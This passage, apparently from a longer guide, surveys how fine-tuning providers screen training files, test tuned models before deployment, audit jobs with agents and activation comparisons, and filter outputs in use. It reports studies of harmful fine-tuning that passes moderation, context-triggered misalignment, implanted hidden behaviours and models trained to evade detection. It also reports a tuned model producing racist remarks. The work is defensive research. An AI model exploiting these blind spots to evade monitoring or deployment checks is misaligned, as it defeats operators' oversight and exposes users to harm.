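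These anecdotes suggest that false positives happen, but they are not enough to estimate how often. Customers whose files pass have little reason to post about it, and readers cannot inspect the refused files, some of which may have broken the rules.

Several developers were most frustrated that the refusal did not identify the offending lines. Identifying them would let an honest customer repair a file in minutes, but it would also show a dishonest one exactly what the check catches. Human review would avoid this problem and give the operator feedback on mistaken refusals. Otherwise the operator may never learn of them, because a refusal leaves no tuned model to test. One developer in the academic's thread asked OpenAI for an exemption and had received no reply almost three weeks later.

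### Datasets that need harmful text

Some legitimate customers cannot remove the harmful text because their models have to learn about it. A company that moderates an internet forum, for example, needs examples of abuse to train a model to recognize it. Amazon describes tuning its own Nova Lite model for content moderation, partly on its internal moderation data, in *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova*, a post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub.

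Microsoft's *Transparency note* recommends fine-tuning for classification, but the company's data check can block examples that a classifier needs. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed with a count of 70 under violence. Ayala's organization needed the flagged examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organization to modify the content filters on models in use, but that approval did not change the check on its training data.

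An operator could handle many of these files better by scoring the prompt and the answer separately. In a moderation dataset, the prompt might be a threat and the answer the single word "harassment". Supervised fine-tuning makes the answer more likely, so this example teaches the model to label threats, not to write them. Safety training data also pairs harmful prompts with safe answers. The SLDR repair described earlier uses 100 such pairs, and an operator who checked only the prompts might reject the examples that restore a model's refusals.

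Medical data is harder to screen, because the sensitive text can be in the answer as well. Under Microsoft's definitions, general information about the warning signs of an eating disorder is rated safe, while a patient's request for help with thoughts of self-harm is rated low severity. A counseling service would need to train on both patients' messages and good replies to them, and a good reply may have to discuss self-harm directly. Whether the file passes would depend on the threshold and on how much of the context the classifier uses. Knowing who the customer is and having a clinician read a sample would help, but both take far longer than an automatic scan.

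### Judging examples one at a time

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that examples that are harmless individually can be harmful together. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because it assesses the content of each example, while the model's behavior after training depends on all the examples combined, the base model and the training settings. An AI agent that reads the whole dataset may notice patterns across examples, but it can still only predict how the trained model will behave. The operator can observe the combined effect only after training, so it has to check the trained model even when every example has passed screening.

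Testing the tuned model is also useful when nobody intends harm. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a developer reported filtering every prompt in a dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool before training, but the tuned model still occasionally produced violent or discriminatory text. The developer suspected that the tool had missed some abusive examples, which may be right. However, Li and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards, so a perfect filter might not have prevented the problem. Testing could reveal the bad outputs whichever explanation is correct.

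## Safety tests on the tuned model before deployment

A deployment gate has to catch models that harmless data has made less safe, as well as models trained on harmful data.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM tuned Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's service. Their policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that training on popular, harmless datasets made the models answer harmful requests significantly more often, though less often than training on openly harmful examples did.

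Narrow tasks can have the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with harmful prompts more often after being tuned on school mathematics, film reviews and code.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations. Refusals may depend mostly on the first few words of an answer, so training that changes how answers begin also changes whether the model refuses. They may depend on a small share of the weights, which a customer's fine-tuning can alter by accident. Or the model may quickly drift back towards its behavior before safety training, because it learned from far more text in that earlier stage. The insurer's letters would fit the first explanation well, since they all start by helping and none gives the model practice in refusing.

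### The study of 150 checkpoints

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how reliably this loss of safety can be measured. They tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and excluded safety-related questions.

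The researchers ran every combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after each pass. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a follow-up experiment added 50.

The test used 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, including insults, terrorism and unqualified medical advice. A separate language model judged the replies, and each tested model's harmfulness score was the share of requests it fulfilled.

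Tuning raised the score substantially in every combination. Further passes through the data either raised it again or left it at the higher level. Scores also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. An operator whose threshold lay between those scores would approve one model and block another made from the same file and settings.

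Some of this variation comes from the test, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. One tuned Llama model scolded the user for requesting insults aimed at Asian students, then wrote racist remarks about them when the researchers repeated the request. Fraser and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times on individual models and generally found that scores varied more after tuning than before.

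In the follow-up experiment, the researchers kept the questions from both datasets but trained the Llama model on its own answers to them. Its harmfulness scores were much lower than after training on the original answers. This suggests that unfamiliar content or formatting causes most of the damage, rather than the training process itself. Customers can't easily avoid such material, though, because they usually pay for tuning to get answers the model doesn't already give.

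The refusal count also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. Given the same request for political insults, the tuned Llama model made a harmless remark about the economy, while the tuned Mistral model produced a list of abuse. The judge counted both answers as fulfilling the request.

Fraser and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tuned GPT-4o mini on the same datasets through OpenAI's service. The tuned model's harmfulness score fell below the base model's. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or use, but they could not see which ones. Scores still varied widely between seeds, and when the tuned model complied, it sometimes wrote threats or sexual insults that they had not seen from the base model.

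### OpenAI's deployment gate

According to the log of one of those GPT-4o mini jobs, OpenAI created the model at 14:45:46 and began evaluating it against its usage policies in the same second. It did not enable the model for use until 14:58:56, about 13 minutes later.

OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each of its 13 categories, so a good result on violence cannot make up for a bad one on self-harm. Some categories are quite specific, with separate ones for hateful content and hateful threats, and for instructions for self-harm and a speaker's stated intention to self-harm. Others are hard for a customer to interpret because OpenAI defines "advice", "sensitive", "highly-sensitive" and "propaganda" by reference to its own policies.

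When OpenAI blocks a model, it names the failed categories in a message attached to the fine-tuning job. The customer's software can also retrieve the result. OpenAI suggests that customers use this information to choose which categories to target in retraining, and that they consult its Model Spec, a public set of rules for its models' behavior, when adding examples.

According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, models tuned through graded training must pass the same safety tests before deployment, and OpenAI automatically screens their training files. Testing the model is especially useful here because the training file reveals so little about what the model will learn. OpenAI does not bill customers for the time its safety tests take.

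Neither guide gives the thresholds, the test prompts or the number of prompts in each category. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers quoted error messages that mention a test called "refusals_v3". The name suggests that OpenAI mainly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. If so, the test may have the same weakness as the refusal count in the checkpoint study, unless OpenAI also rates how harmful the answers are.

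OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. The insurer would want to know whether its model ever admits liability without permission, which is not one of the 13 categories.

### Microsoft's simulated conversations

Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model, as it does with base models, and checks the replies for the same four types of harm as in its data check. If the rate of harmful replies is above an acceptable level, Microsoft refuses to deploy the model, names the types of harm it found and does not charge for the training.

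A conversation can reveal behavior that a single question would miss, such as refusing at first but complying when the user persists. How well Microsoft's test detects such behavior depends on how long the conversations are and what the simulated user tries, but Microsoft describes neither.

Microsoft runs the test in a private workspace for each customer. Because it keeps only the verdict, not the scores, it cannot later distinguish a model that passed easily from one that barely passed, or calculate how many past verdicts a stricter threshold would have changed. Its sample failure message lists the types of harm but not how far the model missed the threshold. Storing the scores without the conversations would solve most of these problems with little loss of privacy.

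Microsoft's description of these safety tests covers the same three older models as its description of the data check. Microsoft probably tests newer models too, since its general tuning guide mentions safety evaluations without limiting them to those three.

### Google's optional evaluations

Google Cloud's tuning guide does not describe a safety test that tuned models must pass before deployment. Customers get training and validation metrics, which indicate how well the model has learned from the examples, and can add an evaluation service to the tuning job for an extra charge. *REST Resource*, Google Cloud's technical reference for tuning jobs, lists the setting for that service as optional.

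These tools help an honest customer find out whether tuning worked, but a customer can deploy a model without using them. Google may also run an undocumented safety test.

### How many prompts a gate needs

A bad model can pass even a well-designed test by luck. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it gets through *n* independent prompts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that misbehaves on 5% of prompts has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of getting through 50 prompts without a failure.

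| Prompts in the test | Clean result if the model fails 0.1% of prompts | If it fails 1% | If it fails 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

By the same formula, an operator that sees no failures in 300 prompts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts.

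A gate with many categories therefore needs many prompts. If an operator divided 440 prompts evenly among 13 categories, each would get about 34. A clean result on 34 prompts shows only that the failure rate in that category is probably below about 8%. Lowering that limit to 1% in all 13 categories would take about 3,900 prompts.

Requiring zero failures is often too strict, however. Suppose the operator is willing to accept a failure rate of 1% but wants to stop models that fail 5% of the time. A test with 300 prompts and up to five allowed failures would pass the acceptable model about 92% of the time and the bad one about 0.2% of the time. A test with 50 prompts and one allowed failure would pass the acceptable model about as often (91%), but would pass the bad one 28% of the time.

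The software that judges the answers can make mistakes, which is another reason to allow some failures. If it wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 prompts with no failures.

False alarms also add up across categories. If each of 13 independent tests wrongly fails 1% of harmless models, the operator blocks 1 − 0.99^13 of them, or about 12%. To keep the total at 1%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%. Real categories overlap, so the same harmless model may fail the tests for both hate and hateful threats. If the tests always made their mistakes on the same models, the total would stay at 1%. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their gates without saying how often they block harmless models.

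### When a job that passed later fails

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer described tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analyzing it. The tuned model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then reran an earlier tuning job whose model had passed, using the same data, seed and settings, and the new model failed too.

Chance could explain one reversal. Fixing the seed removes most of the randomness from training, but Microsoft warns that identical jobs on its own service may in rare cases give different results. The answers to the test prompts can vary too. OpenAI might also have changed the prompts, the threshold or the judging software. However, the reply in the thread suggests a fault in the service. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and the customer might have to wait a day or two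 before retrying a rejected job.

Sometimes the test itself malfunctions. Several customers in the thread on "refusals_v3" saw errors in categories such as hate, and one of them was training on data unrelated to these topics. They received the same assurance about an update, but another customer later reported the problem again. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer described three jobs in May 2026, on two base models, in which OpenAI's system kept hitting internal errors until it ran out of retries. The customer recalled a similar problem in February of that year, which affected several users with harmless datasets.

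An operator should hold back a model when its safety test crashes, because the test hasn't shown whether the model is safe. The operator also needs to tell the customer clearly that the test crashed. Otherwise an honest customer may think the model failed and spend days removing good examples from the training file.

A complaint titled *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* shows how confusing a block can be. The customer was training a model on a small programming language, and OpenAI blocked the job for "harassment". The customer said the material contained no negative words. OpenAI's automated support later said that the failed job had not incurred a charge. The customer did not specify whether the training file or the tuned model had triggered the block, so the deployment gate may not have caused it.

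These reports are too few to give an error rate, but an operator can check its own safety test for such problems. It could keep a small set of models with known verdicts and retest them whenever it changes the prompts or the judging software. If a harmless model in the set then failed, the operator would know to check the test before blocking any customers. It should also count repeated attempts with the same file, since each gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck.

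### Intermediate checkpoints

A single fine-tuning job can produce several usable models, so testing only the last one may miss problems in the others. After a job finishes, Microsoft lets customers deploy any of the three most recent versions. When training uses a grader, OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints that score best on the customer's validation data. Those scores come from the customer's own grader and may not reflect safety at all.

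OpenAI's *Checkpoints* describes a saved checkpoint as "ready to use". OpenAI says in its guides that it assesses the model a job produces, but doesn't say whether it tests each earlier checkpoint separately. In the event log from May 2026, OpenAI creates the checkpoints before it starts the safety test. That order is harmless if the customer cannot call any checkpoint until the test is finished.

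Both companies are clearer about what happens when a customer pauses a job. OpenAI puts the resulting model through its normal safety screening, and Microsoft allows deployment only after its safety evaluations. Pauses can also be routine. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that the company automatically pauses graded training once a job has cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or continue training.

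Google saves intermediate checkpoints by default. According to Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*, it deploys each one to its own endpoint, an address that software can call, while tuning continues. If Google ran a safety test only at the end of the job, these checkpoints would already be deployed.

Every checkpoint that a customer can use needs the same test as the final model. In the checkpoint study, harmfulness scores tended to rise or stay level with further training, so an earlier checkpoint will often be at least as safe as the last one. However, this tendency was found in two small models, and repeated tests of the same checkpoint gave different scores. Also, if the operator repairs the model after the last pass, the earlier checkpoints remain unrepaired. The operator can run fewer tests by testing a checkpoint only when the customer asks to deploy it.

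### Behavior that appears only in particular contexts

More test prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't help much if they all miss the situation in which a model misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) studied this problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Earlier research had found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations to see whether this would prevent the unrelated misbehavior.

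On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompts resemble the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

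In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and did as well as the base model on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers told it they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Retraining a model that fails the safety tests, as OpenAI advises, may not remove the underlying problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could look safe on standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. A customer who adds safe examples until the model passes may therefore have fixed only its answers to the test. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments were small and artificial, and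 that their training data was deliberately bad.

Good training data can have a similar effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but the models carried the behavior over to contexts where it was wrong. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The insurer could run into the same problem if its model learns to include a claimant's medical details in letters to that claimant, then also includes them in a reply to a neighbor who asks about the accident.

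The researchers found these failures because they wrote tests for those specific contexts. A general test might contain very few prompts from them. If one in 1,000 of its prompts resembles the customer's context, and the model misbehaves on a quarter of those, a 300-prompt test has only about a 7% chance of producing at least one failure. Ten prompts written for that context would have about a 94% chance.

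The test should also match the way the customer will use the model. Microsoft tells customers to deploy a model with the same system message (a set of standing instructions) that they used in training. If the operator tests the model without that message, it may miss the behavior that the message triggers. The operator can find the message in the training file, along with other clues about which contexts to test, but using them fully takes an investigation tailored to that dataset.

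## Audits that compare the data, the base model and the tuned model

An operator holds the training file, the base model and the tuned model, and can investigate a tuning job more closely by using all three. The file suggests contexts to test, the tuned model's answers show how it behaves in them, and comparing those answers with the base model's shows whether fine-tuning changed the behavior.

The insurer's model, for example, might reveal a claimant's medical details to a neighbor. An auditor could check by copying the insurer's system message from the file, writing the neighbor's request, and sending them to both the base model and the tuned model. If both models disclosed the details, the weakness was already in the base model, and rejecting the insurer's fine-tuning job would not remove it. If only the tuned model disclosed them, the operator could show the insurer a specific fault and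 probably the examples that caused it.

Anthropic's post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill. Researchers have so far tried to address this by giving audits to AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and uses software tools.

### How the auditing agent works

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, without further training and gave it up to six tools.

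| Tool | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Dataset viewer | Read the training file one example at a time |
| Dataset summary | Have other models read the whole file in chunks and pick out suspicious examples |
| Model queries | Send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers |
| Standard benchmark | Test a model on 330 harmful prompts |
| Adapted benchmark | Run those prompts after rewriting them to resemble the training data |
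| Code | Write and run short programs |

The agent can use the tools in any order and as often as needed. In a typical audit, it reads some examples, guesses what they teach, and tests the guess with prompts in the same style. It then reports its findings and evidence, along with a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserve 0 to 2 for models that answer appropriately throughout, and 9 or 10 for severe failures across many areas. The operator sets a threshold and flags every job whose score reaches it.

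Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful and five harmless models that they had tuned through OpenAI's service. The harmful models were hard cases because OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of their training files. The harmless ones included models tuned on general instructions, protein data and text in Kashmiri. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

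With the fullest set and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 56.2% of the harmful audits and 1% of the harmless ones. It caught each of the eight harmful models at least once.

### Why more tools did not always help

The table gives the detection rate for each set of tools at three false positive rates. Some figures do not correspond to a whole number of audits, so the researchers apparently interpolated them between two thresholds.

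| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset, queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, queries, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, queries, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, queries, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
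| Dataset, queries, adapted benchmark, summary, code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the dataset was the most useful single tool. Queries alone caught almost nothing, because the agent had no information about how to phrase them. Adding queries to dataset access lowered detection at every false positive rate in the table. With more tools, the agent gave harmful models higher and more consistent scores, but it also gave higher scores to some harmless ones. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers even from a harmless model.

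A few such scores make a big difference at low false positive rates. At a 1% rate, adding the code tool to the four-tool set appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but both sets had the same AUROC, 0.811. AUROC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two sets ranked the audits equally well, and the difference in detection probably comes from a handful of harmless audits near the threshold. An operator anxious to avoid false alarms might prefer the dataset, queries and adapted benchmark, which had the highest AUROC (0.865) and caught 45.3% of harmful cases with no false alarms.

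Tools can also distract an agent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a similar agent 56 models, each with an implanted behavior such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. When the researchers added transcripts from another auditing program, the rate fell to 30.9%, because the agent followed up suggestions in the transcripts and probed the model itself only about a third as often. In other cases, it ignored a useful tool or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Every model had an implanted behavior, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

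### One false alarm in 100 audits

The 1% false positive rate in the headline result is one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless models. If the audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.03% to 5.4%. That range is too narrow, because repeated audits of the same model tend to have the same errors. Five models are also a small sample of what customers upload, and a sixth harmless model might trigger a false alarm in most of its audits.

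Now suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. At the headline rates, the agent would find about six of the 10 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 19 would be right. In general, if a share *r* of jobs is harmful, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*dr* ÷ (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Harmful jobs found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
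|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 1 in 179 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 1 in 19 |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 1 in 2.8 |

If the true false positive rate were 5.4%, the middle row would have about 540 false alarms, and only one flag in 97 would be right.

### Human review, cost and delay

As with flagged training files, an operator would do better to have people review these jobs than to reject them all. If each review took an hour, one reviewer could get through 106 flags in less than three working weeks. The agent's report should speed this up, because the reviewer can repeat the prompts that produced harmful answers. But the reviewer would never see the four harmful jobs that the agent missed.

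Some of the false alarms in the study would also have been hard for a person to judge. The model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were rarely coherent or useful. A reviewer might reasonably ask that customer to add safe examples instead of rejecting the job. By contrast, the agent gave the protein model high scores because it misclassified the training data as false medical information, an error a biologist could probably have caught quickly.

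An audit with only the dataset and queries took about 24 turns over several minutes and cost about $1. The researchers' average tuning job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost. An audit with the fullest set of tools costs more and takes longer, and even $1 could be a noticeable share of the bill for a customer tuning on 50 short letters. Several minutes is a small delay compared with the 13 minutes that OpenAI's safety test took in the job log described earlier. Human review would take the longest, especially if the audit flagged a job over a weekend.

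Operators can also spend more on computing to get fewer false alarms. Egler and colleagues tried a "super-agent", which reads the conclusions of 10 separate audits and then investigates further. Using only the dataset and queries, it caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. It would cost at least $10 per job. An operator could save money by running it only on jobs that a single audit flagged, but would then miss any harmful jobs that the first audit missed.

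Claude Sonnet 4 is now several generations old. A newer model might be better at working out what a dataset trains a model to do, but it might also be better at getting harmful answers out of harmless models, so operators can't assume that the false positive rate would fall.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

An agent can find a problem in a model's answers only if it sends a prompt that triggers the problem. An operator has both the base model and the tuned model, so it can also compare their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text.

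In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried this kind of comparison on GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active "features" from a very large set. Some features match recognizable concepts. One, which responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, became more active in models tuned on bad advice.

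The researchers then varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the test of the model's answers still found no misalignment. The answers became misaligned only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers proposed using such features as an early warning. However, they already knew what misbehavior to look for when they searched for the feature, which an operator often doesn't.

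### CANARY step by step

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes a method that does not need examples of the harmful behavior. It produces one score for each tuned model.

1. **Learn the features.** The operator trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations from a middle layer. It does this once per base model.
2. **Run the same prompts.** The operator gives both models 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the customer's field, such as questions about insurance claims, and records their activations at the end of each prompt. Neither model has to write an answer.
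3. **Subtract and filter.** For each prompt, the operator subtracts the base model's activations from the tuned model's and passes the difference through the autoencoder. It sets the features associated with writing style and formatting to zero.
4. **Score the change.** If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the numbers left in the filtered difference, the prompt's score is *d*₁² + *d*₂² + …, and the model's score is the average over all prompts.
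5. **Compare with clean jobs.** The operator flags the model if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless tuned models.

In the main experiment, Parekh tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on medical questions and made between 1% and 20% of the answers harmful. The AUROC was 1.000 at every level. A comparison method based on generated text found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Tuning the model on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced no signal, which suggests that the score does not respond to just any change in the model.

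The perfect result probably overstates the method's accuracy. At 1% contamination, the average harmful score was 3.28 standard deviations above the average clean score. If the scores followed a normal distribution, which Parekh assumes when calculating the method's limits, that gap would give an AUROC of about 0.99, and the two-standard-deviation threshold would catch about 90% of harmful cases. Two groups that overlap slightly can easily show no overlap in a small sample.

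False alarms also remain a problem. Parekh puts the false positive rate at that threshold below 2.5%. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, a rate of 2.5% would produce about 250 false alarms. Even if CANARY caught all 10, only about one in 26 flagged jobs would be harmful.

Parekh tested the method on four models with between 0.5 and 2 billion weights. On three of them, its AUROC was at least 0.95 with 5% or 10% harmful data. On the fourth, SmolLM2, it was only about 0.82 because the model's clean scores varied so much. On the Qwen model, training a small LoRA adapter instead of all the weights reduced the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. This is a serious limitation for hosted services, since Microsoft trains customers' models with LoRA and Google offers adapters of similar size. Parekh has not tested the method on models with 70 billion weights or more, and calls this the most important open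 problem.

The method also depends on having suitable clean models for comparison. Parekh's clean models came from the same field as the harmful ones and used the same training settings. An operator that serves insurers, game studios and hospitals might need a separate set of clean models for each kind of work, because these customers' harmless jobs may change a model by very different amounts.

If CANARY flags a model, the same measurements can guide the operator's next step. An auditing agent could start with the highest-scoring prompts, which produced harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for prompts with middling scores. Parekh also reduced one model's harmful answers from 70% to 10% by switching off a few features during use. An operator could offer this repair instead of rejecting the job.

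### Other ways to read the difference

A reviewer can use CANARY's score to detect that something has changed, but not to find out what the model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, translated the differences between the base and tuned models' activations into related words and gave these to an agent. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 tuned models, against 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. Neither agent saw the training data. In *AuditBench*, tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting tools, but those activation tools did not subtract the base model's activations from the tuned model's.

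The traces were much fainter when the training data was varied. A file of near-identical claims letters would probably leave clear traces, while a general customer-service dataset might leave very few.

Another approach is to make the tuned model describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter on about 600 models with known behaviors, then attached it to new models. On nine covertly harmful models, at least one of its five best guesses was right 57.8% of the time. The adapter takes substantial resources to develop but few to apply to each new fine-tuning job. Its main fault is that it often reports behaviors a model doesn't have, which would cause many false alarms when nearly all jobs are harmless.

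Comparisons of output probabilities need no access to activations. On ordinary text, *Diff Mining* (2026) found words related to about a third of the biases researchers had implanted. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested comparisons of weights, activations and outputs on the same models, each derived from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The best method compared weights and ranked a revealing word among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The paper also found that models trained to evade one kind of comparison could do so, and that no single method caught them all.

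For each harmful model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a harmless one on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false because the harmless models produced the same results. An operator that compares a tuned model only with its base model could likewise mistake an ordinary effect of fine-tuning for evidence of harm.

### Use by operators

Developers already audit their own frontier models before release, as *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes. But to audit every customer's fine-tuning job, an operator has to run thousands of audits cheaply and with few false alarms. Egler and colleagues write that their agent needs more work before an operator could use it in production.

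Some groundwork for these audits exists for closed models. OpenAI has run experiments on GPT-4o, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions about another model's activations, including one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers train these models on the base model and can then apply them to tuned versions without retraining, which would suit an operator with many customers. The OpenAI and Microsoft guides discussed earlier describe data checks and safety tests, but not an audit that examines the training file and both models together. Either company may run one without announcing it.

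## Monitoring tuned models in use

A tuned model can pass its tests and still go wrong once people use it. A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts will usually get through a 300-prompt test without a failure, but if an insurer uses it to draft 10,000 letters a month, about 10 will be bad. The operator still has a chance to catch them, because the insurer has no copy of the weights and every claim and draft must pass through the operator's machines. The operator can check both there, including in situations that nobody thought to test.

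### Filters on prompts and outputs

The simplest check is a filter, which is a classifier much like those that screen training files. An input filter scores the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter scores the answer before the customer receives it.

An input filter stops an openly harmful request before the model uses compute to answer it, but it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent prompt. It would let through the remark about a fishing trip that triggered Dubiński and colleagues' poisonous-recipe model, so the operator also needs an output filter. Microsoft says it checks both prompts and outputs in real time on the models it hosts, including fine-tuned ones.

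When a service streams its answers, showing each word as the model produces it, the user may have read half of a harmful answer before an output filter reacts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, if a user's activity looks suspicious, OpenAI can hold back the whole stream while it runs extra checks, and the user sees nothing if the answer fails. OpenAI presents this as part of the safeguards it introduced with GPT-5, which is newer than the models its customers can still tune. The guide also mentions safety checks on "all fine-tuned models", but it refers readers to the tests before deployment for details, so it doesn't establish that tuned models get the newer runtime checks.

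### Customers who loosen the filters

Google Cloud lets customers set the blocking threshold for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Its filters give each text two scores from 0 to 1, one for how likely it is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. One sample answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for severity. By default, the programming interface uses both scores, while the web console uses only probability.

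From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, these four filters are off unless the customer turns them on. Customers cannot change the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. The personal information filter could cause problems for the insurer, whose letters legitimately contain claimants' details, because a filter can't distinguish a letter to the claimant from one to a neighbor by the text alone.

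Some customers need looser filters, such as a company whose moderation model has to process abusive content. But loosening filters is riskier on a tuned model, because fine-tuning may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An operator could therefore let customers switch off a filter only if the tuned model did well in the corresponding category of its safety test.

### Model monitors and probes

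An operator can also have a second language model read and judge each exchange. This monitor can follow detailed instructions and use more context than a simple classifier, but the operator has to pay to run two models.

A linear probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads the tuned model's activations instead of its text. If *h* is the list of activations from one layer, a common form of probe calculates

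*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)),

where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The operator might block anything above 0.9 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.9 for review.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that a probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds only its own calculation. A layer of Llama 3.1 70B produces 8,192 activations for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation once, while the model needs about 70 billion multiplications to process the token.

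### The CIFR benchmark

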